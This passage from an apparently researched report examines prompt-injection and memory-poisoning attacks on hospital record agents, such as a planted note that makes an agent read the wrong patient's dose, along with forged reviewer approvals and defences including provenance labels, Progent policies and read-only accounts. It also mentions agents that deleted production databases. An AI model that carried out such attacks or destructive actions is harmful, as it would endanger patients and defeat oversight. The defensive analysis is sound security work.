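Louck's design sets a memory's authority by the channel it arrived through. Content from outside cannot authorise an important action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer but cannot authorise such an action either. This applies to a summary even if its wording looks harmless or the link to its source is missing. Users and trusted tools can authorise actions, but a tool's output is treated as untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted.

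An agent can still legitimately act on an outside claim if two independent trusted sources confirm the specific value involved, or if the user approves that exact action. Two databases count as independent only if different organisations or departments control them and they share no upstream data. A single hospital may not have two such sources for the location of a patient's data, in which case the agent would have to ask a member of staff.

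Louck checked a simplified model of the design with software that explores every state the model can reach. The model had three memory slots and up to two sessions, and it required two trusted sources for confirmation. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted memory authorised an important action without confirmation or approval. The software did find successful attacks on rules that rely on a memory's content or on breakable links, and on a version that did not record a memory's origin when it was written.

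The checker also showed that no single step could take this model from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck uses a written argument to extend the result to any number of memories and sessions, but no computer has checked that argument in full.

The proofs assume that the software labels every source correctly, that the attacker can't break the cryptography, and that nobody has taken over the channel for user approval. They don't cover how to trace a value that a model pieced together from several memories. Correct labelling is the hardest assumption to meet in practice, because a hospital has to decide which systems to trust and keep its connections to them secure.

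### Following the false note

If the note about patient A arrived in a referral letter, both MemLineage and Louck's design label it as outside content. The label should carry over to the agent's summary of the letter. If the agent then tries to delete patient A's supposedly empty record, either design would block the deletion or require approval.

The doctor's question about patient A's last dose is harder to protect because the agent only has to read data to answer it. Louck explicitly excludes such answers from the guarantee, and MemLineage deliberately lets untrusted memories contribute to them. The agent could therefore still report patient B's dose instead of patient A's. Louck's design can show where the memory came from, which might alert the doctor. A hospital could instead classify every query to patient records as sensitive, but staff would face far more requests for approval.

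The outcome also depends on who supplied the note. If it came from an ordinary user, as in MINJA, MemLineage would label it clean because it treats users' prompts as trusted. Louck treats messages from other users as untrusted, but this helps only if the software records which user each memory came from and treats even colleagues as untrusted.

Provenance is most clearly useful after someone finds the note. The signature and log show who or what wrote it, and the graph lists the memories derived from it, so staff can remove those too and stop the agent from relearning the false claim. A-MemGuard can leave a bad memory out of an answer, but it keeps no comparable record of where the memory came from.

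### Error rates, costs and realism

The tests used different attacks and definitions of success, so the rates below allow only a loose comparison.

| Defence and test | Attack success without it | With it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard on EHRAgent, two small models | 100% | 6% to 36% | About twice as many tokens |
| MemLineage, three scripted attacks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 ms to write a memory, 0.7 ms to check eight |
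| MemLineage, GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% | 0% | As above |
| Louck's design, eight models, attacks that hide the source | 68% | 0% | 0.0013 ms per decision |

MemLineage's zero in the scripted test is weak evidence of how it would perform in use, because the test replayed fixed sequences and did not call a language model. The result does show that the rules block the attacks they were designed for. A version with signatures alone stopped only the AgentPoison-style attack, in which an unregistered writer had added the records.

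In live tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, Ouyang and Hou ran only 20 trials without the defence and 20 with it, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the harmful action, even without a defence.

Louck's evidence is broader. For each way of hiding the source, none of 192 attempts succeeded, which puts the true rate in those scenarios below about 2%. The design also stopped every attack in 96 trials with Mem0, a commercially used memory system, whereas half succeeded without the design. But a fixed rule outside the model blocks the attacks, so testing more models mostly confirms that the software applies the rule. Wrong labels are a more likely cause of failure. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

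Louck reports that attacks that hide the source succeeded 47% of the time against a "MemLineage-style" defence. This defence was Louck's own simplified version and assumes that summarising breaks the link to the source. MemLineage's main setting links a new memory to everything in the model's input, so the 47% does not measure that system. When Louck made the simplified version refuse unclear cases, attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

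Both source-tracking designs add almost no delay compared with a call to a language model, which takes hundreds or thousands of milliseconds. The larger burden is labelling sources and answering requests for approval, which neither study measured in a working organisation. Healthcare was one of the 12 fields in Louck's scenarios, but the harmful actions were payments, purchases, changed settings and data transfers. Wei and colleagues tested a medical agent, but the attack was aimed at deletion. None of the three studies tested an attack that swaps one patient for another.

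## Can a destructive command be blocked after the agent has been deceived?

A hospital can stop a deceived agent from deleting records, because the database can reject the command regardless of why the agent wrote it. It is harder to stop the agent from reading the wrong patient's record, because reading records is its job. A check can catch that error only by comparing the patient in the agent's query with the patient the user asked about.

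The model's own caution does not reliably block destructive commands. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, working tools for managing cloud systems, databases and files, with no added defence. Carefully worded instructions to destroy data succeeded in 73% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the agent planned its steps in advance. The models sometimes noticed that the damage would be permanent and asked for confirmation. Newer models may refuse more often, but a hospital would still be relying on the model that the attacker is trying to deceive.

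### Ordinary database controls

Each database account has a list of permissions, and the database checks every command against that list before running it. If an account has read-only permission, the database returns an error for any command to delete a row or remove a table.

EHRAgent answers questions without needing to change records, so it should work just as well with a read-only account. However, some databases contain stored functions that run with their owner's permissions, and a read-only account may still be able to change data by calling one. An administrator has to withdraw access to those functions separately. The agent's program may also find a more powerful credential elsewhere on the machine, as happened at PocketOS.

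Row-level permissions limit which rows an account can see or change. A hospital could let staff on one ward see only that ward's patients, and the database would apply the condition to every query. If all questions arrive through the agent's account, the database can't apply different rules to a cardiologist and a receptionist unless the software around the agent passes on the user's identity with each request. Other permissions are still needed. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, for example, row-level rules do not apply to the command that empties a whole table.

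Separate credentials for testing and production limit the damage when an agent is wrong about which system a command will affect. The databases in the PocketOS and Opus 5 accidents would both have survived if the agents had had access only to test credentials.

Some agents need to delete data. Software can hold each deletion until a person approves it, then run it from an account the agent can't access. The approval request should show the database's name and the number of rows affected, both taken from the database itself, because a person who sees only the agent's description of the command may be misled by the agent's mistake.

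All these controls are fairly coarse. An agent that books appointments needs permission to change the appointments table, and a simple table permission covers every patient's appointments.

### GuardAgent: turning access rules into code

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe GuardAgent, a second agent that checks whether the first has followed a set of written rules. They tested it on EHRAgent with rules about which hospital staff may see which data.

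GuardAgent receives the rules, the user's role and question, and a log of what EHRAgent did. It retrieves a similar past case from its own memory. A model then writes a plan for the check and turns it into a short program that compares the tables and columns EHRAgent used with those the role may see. If the program finds a forbidden item, GuardAgent denies the request and lists what the user may not see.

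GuardAgent checks requests with a program because models can be too lenient when they check rules in plain language. In one published case, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis tables, but nurses had no access to diagnoses. A model checking the request in plain language added the diagnosis table to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request. GuardAgent's program compared the required tables with the original permitted list and blocked the request.

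The test set, EICU-AC, contains 316 examples based on the eICU collection. Each one pairs a question with the role of physician, nurse or administrator. The correct decision is to refuse 162 and allow 154. Clinicians, with help from ChatGPT, decided what each role could see.

The table compares GuardAgent with three alternatives. GPT-4 was the model in the first three rows, and Llama Guard is a filter designed to detect harmful text.

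| Method | Forbidden requests refused | Share of refusals that were correct | Forbidden requests refused with every forbidden item listed | Permitted requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Review in plain language | 100% | 95.3% | 67.9% | 100% |
| Rules added to EHRAgent's own instructions | 90.7% | 76.6% | 50.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard | 3.1% | 100% | n/a | 100% |

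GuardAgent had the highest overall accuracy, at 98.7%, but the plain-language review protected privacy better, letting through none of the 162 forbidden requests while GuardAgent let through four. The review also wrongly refused about eight permitted requests, so the 100% in its last column can't be right as the paper defines that measure. With a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods' overall accuracy differed by only two requests out of 316.

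Putting the rules in EHRAgent's own instructions reduced its accuracy the most. The agent answered only about five of the 154 permitted questions correctly, down from all 154 without the rules. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra burden on the agent.

The results provide little evidence about poisoning, since nobody attacked the agent in this test. GuardAgent also imitates past cases stored in its memory, so an attacker might be able to poison that memory too. The log it examined included EHRAgent's final answer, so the program had already run. A check at that point can withhold an answer from a nurse but can't undo a deletion, so a hospital would have to run the check before the program runs.

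An ordinary database can also enforce rules about roles, tables and columns without a model. GuardAgent would be more useful for rules that don't correspond to a database permission. The researchers tested some of these rules on a web-browsing agent, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. With GPT-4, GuardAgent caught 80% of the violations.

### When the reviewer is compromised

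GuardAgent still depends on a model to write the right check. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer fails completely. In the system tested, one agent gathers information, a reviewer approves or rejects the task, and a third agent carries it out on a small database of email records. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, recorded real changes to the data.

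To simulate memory poisoning, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged an approval every time. Without further checks, all 24 unsafe tasks went ahead in each of three runs. The researchers then made the last agent check a signature on the approval and look up the action in a separate policy. These checks blocked every unsafe task and allowed all 36 safe ones.

The policy provided most of the protection. When the attacker had the signing key, the policy alone stopped every unsafe task, while the signature check alone stopped none. A signature can show who issued an approval, but not whether the signer was authorized to approve that action.

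The researchers built the first version of the policy from the same labels they used to grade the test, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. They got the same result with a hand-written list of permitted actions, which agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A hospital's first list would probably contain mistakes, and the test did not measure their effect.

In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a forged approval, and this time a real model acted as reviewer. It never approved an unsafe task, but the forgery led it to block about half of the safe ones. An attacker can therefore disrupt an agent's work without getting a harmful command through. Removing the forged claims before the review cut the share of safe tasks blocked to 7%.

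### Progent: rules on tools and their arguments

*Progent* describes a system that applies least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. The system sits between the agent and its tools and checks every tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient and message for an email tool.

Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow the agent to send messages only to one named colleague. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

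Writing rules for every possible request by hand would take too long, so a model writes them from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. But sometimes the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read outside text, such as when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list in an email. The model may therefore propose new rules after a tool returns a result, and by then hostile text may have influenced it.

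Progent handles this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If so, the update is an expansion and requires approval, even if the new policy also removes other permissions. Otherwise, the update only narrows the agent's permissions or leaves them unchanged.

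The operator can set Progent to refuse all expansions, accept them all, accept them only for certain tools, or ask a person to approve them. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates required approval.

### Progent's results

In a 2025 version of the paper, the researchers tested Progent on EHRAgent under the AgentPoison attack, in which planted records make the agent issue a deletion command. Their handwritten policy forbade two functions, one that deletes a database and one that runs any SQL query. The attack's success rate fell to zero, and performance on normal questions fell slightly. After a refusal, the agent could rewrite its program and answer the question properly.

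The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers treated the deletion function as one of the agent's available tools and the policy named that function, so the rule could hardly fail. The ban on free SQL is more informative. It blocked a much broader route to deletion with little loss of capability, because the agent could still load and filter tables with its other functions.

The other tests used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents that use tools. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies.

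| Benchmark | Version of the paper | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2025 | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| AgentDojo | 2026 | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 2025 | 70.3% | 7.3% |
| ASB | 2026 | 70.3% | 3.9% |

A hand-written list of trusted tools reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero in the 2025 version. Most attacks that got past the model-written policies on ASB used hostile tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

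For the 2026 figures, the researchers automatically accepted every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but this gives little protection when every request is approved. On AgentDojo, the initial policy accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, cutting it to 2.5% before any updates.

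The results of the 2025 tests also depended heavily on the model that wrote the policy. With four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, allowing updates substantially increased attack success. Updates were also slow, taking 7.20 seconds of an average 13.25-second task. The agent itself took 4.50 seconds, and writing the first policy took 1.55. Checking the tool calls took only 0.002 seconds, so a hospital with fixed, hand-written rules would notice no delay.

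On the AgentDojo benchmark, the researchers let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but a hospital could not apply that rule to patient records, because a read-only tool can still give an agent the wrong patient's data.

### A worked example: the right table, the wrong patient

Suppose a doctor asks when patient A last received a certain drug. The agent retrieves the false note described in the previous section, which says that patient A's data has moved to patient B's record. The policy's only rule allows the agent to read the admissions and prescriptions tables.

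If the note leads the agent to delete patient A's supposedly outdated prescriptions, the software refuses the call because no rule allows it. But if the note leads the agent to read patient B's prescriptions, the software allows the call because the rule permits reading that table, and the doctor gets patient B's dose.

The extra rule has to tie the patient number to the question:

allow read(table, patient) when table ∈ {admissions, prescriptions} and patient = A

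| What the agent tries to do | Table rule only | With the patient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read patient A's prescriptions | Allows | Allows |
| Delete patient A's prescriptions | Refuses | Refuses |
| Read patient B's prescriptions | Allows | Refuses |
| Look up the wrong drug for patient A | Allows | Allows |

The patient number in the rule must be taken from the doctor's question before the agent consults its memory. Otherwise, the false note could change the rule as well as the program. Progent meets this condition with its first policy, which the model writes from the user's request alone.

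Suppose the model reads the note and then proposes replacing patient A with patient B in the policy. The new policy has the same number of permissions, but it allows a call that the old one did not, so the solver classifies it as an expansion. A doctor who sees a request to open patient B's record for a question about patient A has a good chance of spotting the problem, but an approver that accepts everything would let it through.

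The rule does not fit every real question. Hospital tables often identify a stay instead of a patient, so the software may have to look up whose stay it is. A question such as how many patients had a pH test last year names no patient, so it would need a separate rule that allows totals but not individual records. If the hospital really has merged two patients' records, the rule will block a correct query until someone approves it.

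The database could enforce the same limit with a row-level permission. During the request, it would show the agent only patient A's rows, whatever program the agent wrote. The program must not be able to change this permission. If the agent looks up another patient, the database will usually return an empty result instead of an error, and the agent might report that this patient never received the drug. The software should therefore tell the doctor when a query includes a patient outside the permitted rows.

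### When a tool can run any code

A rule that allows or forbids a tool by name works well if the tool does one thing, but badly if the tool runs whatever code it receives. A call that counts a patient's lab tests and a call that deletes them would have the same tool name and differ only in their code.

Checking code for forbidden words is unreliable, as the Opus 5 accident showed. It can also block harmless code, such as a query that mentions a column recording whether an entry has been deleted.

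In the Progent test on EHRAgent, the researchers avoided the problem by treating the functions inside the agent's program as separate tools. This protects the data only if the program has no other way to reach it. General-purpose Python can open files and connect to other systems, so the program would have to run in a sandbox that allows only the approved functions.

A hospital could also replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as a function that takes a patient number and a drug and returns the date of the last dose. Rules on arguments would then be easy to write, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that is the reason for letting it write programs. For questions that still require the agent to write its own code, a read-only account and row-level permissions are more dependable protection, because they apply to whatever the code does.

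### Keeping untrusted data away from sensitive actions

Progent checks what a call would do. Information-flow systems also check which data influenced the agent's decision to make the call, as MemLineage and Louck's design do for an agent's memory. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how these systems work. One set of labels marks data as trusted or untrusted, and only trusted data may lead to a sensitive action. A second set records who may read each piece of data, so that the agent can't send it to anyone else.

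CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply such labels while the agent works. Both face the problem that once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can no longer do anything sensitive.

Both systems therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. They store the text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the text when necessary. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, but then restricts what that model may do.

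A fixed plan can still use a wrong value. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the agent had to get a guest's identity number from a message. Hostile text in the message changed the number, so the agent followed its plan exactly and gave access to the wrong person. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a stricter policy on the door tool might have prevented this. In the wrong-patient error, the program likewise performs the right steps on the wrong record.

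Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which labels tools, agents and databases. A tool's label shows, for example, whether it reads or writes and how sensitive its action is. SEAgent graphs how information flows between these components and blocks forbidden paths, such as one from an unverified outside source to a tool that makes a sensitive change. It allows anything its rules don't forbid, so a missing rule could let a harmful action through, whereas Progent refuses anything its rules don't allow, so a missing rule would mostly stop legitimate work.

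EHRAgent would be hard to fit into CaMeL or FIDES, because its planning model has to see records of past cases. If the system treats those records as untrusted, it has to hide them from the planner, and the agent loses the benefit of its memory. If it treats them as trusted, a poisoned record can influence the plan. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user is trustworthy, which is not true in a MINJA attack.

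Like MemLineage and Louck's design, these systems could stop the false note about patient A from causing a deletion, but they would normally still let the agent read patient B's record.

### The cost in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues report that information-flow systems have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller loss for CaMeL, which completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens.

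Ji and colleagues report no such loss for SEAgent. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, and no attack in their benchmarks succeeded. It probably helps that SEAgent interferes only when a rule matches. The researchers also wrote its rules for the types of attack they then tested.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests are unfair to information-flow systems because they compare them with an undefended agent that acts without asking anyone. Many real products ask the user before any action with consequences. When the researchers added that requirement, a basic labelling system completed as many tasks as an agent without labels and needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals.

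Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary conflicts. It completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. It also lets a user vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

No people took part in this test. The researchers counted how often the agent would have asked the user, and they assumed the user would say yes. Fewer requests might make users read each one more carefully, but vouching for an email also means vouching for any hostile sentence in it. A busy doctor could easily miss one in a referral letter several pages long.

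### The objection about fixed benchmarks

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues objected that researchers had tested these systems only on fixed sets of attacks written before the defences existed. Text filters had looked just as strong until other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which filtered text or trained the model to resist, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. A low score on AgentDojo shows that a system stops AgentDojo's attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack against it.

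The objection is slightly overstated, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper. The Progent paper had already tested three attacks on the model that updates Progent's policy. Overall attack success rose only a little, but one attack raised it from 2.8% to 12.5% on the banking tasks, a large increase where errors are expensive.

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the researchers tried only one attack template on a weak model, which may not have been able to follow more elaborate instructions. They describe the result as a single small data point.

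*AutoDojo* (2026), a broader test, generates attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped fixed attacks. The finding covers both text filters and systems such as CaMeL, so it does not show that checks on actions fail as badly as filters do. The fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so a low success rate on that test does not show that a defence works.

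Fixed rules should hold up better than filters, because a database will reject a deletion from a read-only account however the request is worded. An attacker who knows the defence would instead try to exploit a policy that a model wrote, a wrong label or a hurried approval, or cause harm that the rules permit. Progent explicitly excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks on the text of an answer. Reading the wrong patient's record can be an attack of the first kind, and neither AgentDojo nor ASB was designed to measure it.

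## What do the risks and defences mean for a hospital?

The record-reading tools that large vendors offered hospitals in 2026 mostly read charts or drafted text for staff to approve, so misleading answers and drafts were a more immediate risk than deleted records. A hospital can restore deleted records from backups, but it can't undo treatment based on the wrong patient's data.

### What agents in hospitals can do today

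OpenAI offers a plugin that connects ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, to records kept in software from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only, so it can't update records, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and sees only the charts that account can already open. HLTH's *OpenAI Integrates ChatGPT With Epic EHRs* (2026) reported that UCSF Health was piloting the ChatGPT connection in September.

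Other tools draft text for approval. Epic's assistant Art listens to a visit and drafts the note for the clinician to review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). More than 300 healthcare organisations use Art's summaries of patient records. Oracle, a rival supplier, also advertises agents that summarise charts and draft notes and orders.

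There is less evidence of agents that change records themselves. An Epic executive quoted by TechTarget described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports, enters incidental findings in the patient's record and schedules follow-up appointments. It is unclear from the remark whether a person approves each step.

Agents are also gaining access to more systems. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's agents will be able to perform tasks in other companies' software. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027. Epic has not specified what those agents will be able to do there.

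### How far these tools differ from EHRAgent

| | EHRAgent in the experiments | OpenAI's Epic connection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | De-identified research records | Live patient records |
| How it gets data | Writes and runs its own program | Sends requests through FHIR, a standard interface for health records |
| Permissions | Those of the agent's database account | Those of the clinician who signed in |
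| Can it change records? | Depends on the database account | No |
| Shared memory of past programs | Yes | None described in the set-up guide |

The success rates of AgentPoison and MINJA can't be applied directly to this product, because the set-up guide describes no memory of past cases for these attacks to poison, and a read-only connection would block a deletion.

Hostile or false text could still enter through the chart. Some of Epic's summaries include notes from other healthcare organisations, and 68% of surveyed users said these summaries had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. A false statement in an outside note could reach the doctor through the same summaries.

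The read-only limit also covers only the connection to Epic. Codex can write and run code, so what it does with patient data after reading it depends on its other tools and permissions. OpenAI's examples let clinicians identify a patient by full name. If two patients share a name, this could bring up the wrong chart even without an attacker, so a record number is safer.

### Why a wrong answer can be worse than a deletion

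Staff would quickly notice if a whole table disappeared, but the loss could still do serious harm before anyone restored the data. *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service that affected over 80% of its computer systems and led to thousands of cancelled services. A small deletion may be harder to spot. If an agent removed one allergy from a chart, the patient would appear not to have it.

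To recover deleted data, a database administrator loads the last good backup and, if the database keeps a log of changes, replays the log up to the moment before the deletion. Without such a log, a hospital that makes nightly backups could lose most of a day's entries if data is deleted at 3 p.m.

If a doctor asks an agent for patient A's last dose and it gives patient B's, the database is still correct, so restoring a backup would not help. The hospital has to find out who saw the answer and what they did with it. If the doctor signs a note containing the wrong dose, the error becomes part of patient A's record and enters later backups. It may also spread to other hospitals through record sharing. Organisations using Epic exchanged 9 billion records in 2025.

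### Medical agents that browse the web

Qiu and colleagues tested an agent that could search the web and send email. They gave it health questions that patients and clinicians might search for, and added hostile or false pages to copies of real search results. They ran each experiment three times. The table shows average success rates for four of the seven models.

| Attacker's goal | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 |
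|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats false information | 58% | 76% | 90% | 30% |
| Agent ranks a chosen product or service higher | 21% | 19% | 34% | 7% |
| Agent emails the user's conversation to the attacker | n/a | 39% | 100% | 10% |
| Agent gives the user a malicious link | 32% | 43% | 66% | 24% |

The false information was mostly about invented products and services, such as a grant for transplant patients, so the first row doesn't show how often an agent would repeat a wrong dose. In the email test, the user had allowed the agent to send messages without confirmation. A hospital could prevent that attack by requiring approval for each email or by not giving the agent an email tool.

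Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are especially vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1's results fit that conclusion, but o1, also a reasoning model, resisted two of the three attacks tested on both models better than GPT-4o did. Llama's low attack success rates may reflect limited ability more than caution, because the researchers suspect it often failed to follow the attacker's instructions. All of these models are now old, and none had access to patient records.

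### What a least-privilege design stopped

In a June 2026 test closer to hospital work, Kearns (*Why Trust Your Agent?*) compared two versions of an application that writes medical reports, including Covid-19 reports based partly on chest X-rays. The original version gave one agent access to all the data and tools, and assembled the model's input on the user's computer, where the user could alter it.

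The redesign divided the work among four agents and gave each only the data and tools for its part. It assembled the input on the server, screened incoming requests for signs of injection and blocked agents from using any tool not on their lists. Kearns ran 20 attacks through each route on each of five small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The routes included text in stored X-ray records that the agent retrieved and the free-text fields of the patient's visit record.

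| Attacks | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks through retrieved records | 31% | 10% |
| All attacks through data fields | 42% | 25% |
| Attacks outside the report's task, such as leaking data or misusing tools | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the diagnosis through retrieved records | 48% | 20% |
| Changing the diagnosis through data fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last three rows regroup the attacks in the first two. The redesign stopped nearly all the attacks that required extra access, and no attack on it disclosed a patient's record. But it barely affected attempts to change the diagnosis through the visit record, because the report-writing agent's job was to read that text and state a diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its stated probability. Kearns points out that an altered report looks like a normal one.

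The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, though each report typically took 5 to 72 seconds longer. The tests can't show which change mattered most. Logs link the screening and the tool lists to at most 12 of the 43 attacks that failed only against the redesign. The patient records were synthetic, one person designed and scored the attacks, and none of the attacks was adapted to the new defences.

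Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy the image-analysis tool's result into the finished report, so that the language model can't change it. Nobody has tested this in the application. For the last-dose question, ordinary software could similarly show the patient number, drug and date directly from the database beside the agent's answer, so that a doctor could see if the data belonged to someone else.

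### Measured and imagined risks in health AI

The January 2026 framework by Abtahi and colleagues covers a wider range of medical AI, including systems that read scans or allocate organs. It combines laboratory results with eight invented attack scenarios, which are much weaker evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically succeed at least 60% of the time | Laboratory tests, largely on general text and image collections |
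| The number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data | Measured for some backdoors, then extended to health AI by argument |
| Hospitals would take 6 to 12 months or longer to notice | Expert estimate |
| One poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Scenario |
| Comparing the answers of several different models could expose poisoning | Untested proposal |

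The researchers rate their confidence in five scenarios as medium and in three as low. None gets a high rating, which they reserve for scenarios that health-related experiments directly support. Their estimate of detection time is 6 to 12 months in the paper's abstract but "often" 12 to 24 months or more in its conclusion.

The claim about sample numbers is too broad, because Yang and colleagues' attacks without a trigger needed a large share of poisoned examples.

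In the proposed defence, a hospital runs several different models and staff investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. This might reveal that one model was trained on poisoned data. It would be less useful against a poisoned memory or referral letter, because every model would read the same false statement and they might all agree.

### A checklist for the whole life of a model

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (October 2026), Goh, Liu and colleagues propose checks before and after a hospital starts using a model. They divide the work among the developer, the hospital's IT security team, its clinical governance committee (which oversees the quality and safety of care) and the clinicians who use the system. The article is a viewpoint, and they acknowledge that hospitals still need to test the scheme in practice.

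The most useful feature of Goh and colleagues' proposal is that every check has an owner. For example, the developer records where the training data came from, and IT security verifies those records. Goh and colleagues also suggest that a poisoned model's faulty reasoning is more likely to show in complex clinical cases than in exam questions. That may be true of a general bias, but complex cases will not reveal a backdoor unless they contain its trigger.

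The scheme also has stronger safeguards for actions than for answers. A clinician must approve a change to a record, but an ordinary answer passes only through a content filter. That filter would miss the disclosure of another patient's prescription list, because the list contains nothing it would flag as harmful. The checklist includes incident response plans but not backups.

### Backup, access and audit duties

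In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA already requires hospitals to keep retrievable exact copies of electronic patient data and to have plans for restoring lost data and continuing critical work in an emergency. Testing these plans is "addressable", which means a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why testing is not appropriate.

The same rule requires a unique identity for each user, a way to record activity in systems that hold patient data, and regular reviews of those activity records. If an agent opened every chart through one shared account, it would be hard to tell who had requested which chart. Individual sign-in, as in OpenAI's Epic connection, avoids this problem.

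In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule that would make nearly all the safeguards mandatory and require written procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours. The proposal isn't binding until the department issues a final rule, so a hospital should check its current status before relying on either the existing or the proposed rule.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires hospitals to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and to test their security measures regularly. It counts accidental loss and alteration of personal data as data breaches, as well as disclosure. If an agent deleted records, the hospital would normally have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the deletion, unless it was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The NIS2 cybersecurity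 directive, which EU countries apply through national law, adds duties on backups, disaster recovery and suppliers.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate their training data, pre-trained components or inputs. Hospitals that use these systems must arrange human oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues object that the Act does not specifically require adversarial testing of medical devices, but developers of high-risk devices must still address poisoning.

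An agent that reads records is most likely to count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, so hospitals also need to check when those duties apply.

### Does privacy law make poisoning harder to detect?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR can hide poisoning by limiting how hospitals compare data across patients. Their main example is the earlier scenario of patients with scripted medical histories. Each visit looks normal, so investigators would have to compare many patients' visits to see the pattern.

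The researchers acknowledge that both laws allow data processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes. They describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Hospitals may still avoid such analysis for fear of breaking the rules, but the framework does not measure how much this delays detection.

The argument is weaker for attacks on an agent's memory, because a hospital can check its own access logs, which HIPAA requires it to review, to see whether an agent opened patient B's chart to answer a question about patient A. It is stronger when several hospitals train a model together without sharing their records, because no hospital can inspect the others' data.

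### One deployment, from purchase to recovery

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that answers questions about patients, drafts notes and stores useful facts between sessions. The developer documents where the model came from, how it was trained and what the agent stores. IT security verifies the documents and arranges independent tests for backdoors. The clinical governance committee limits the agent to certain wards and tasks, and the privacy officer checks that the contract covers patient data.

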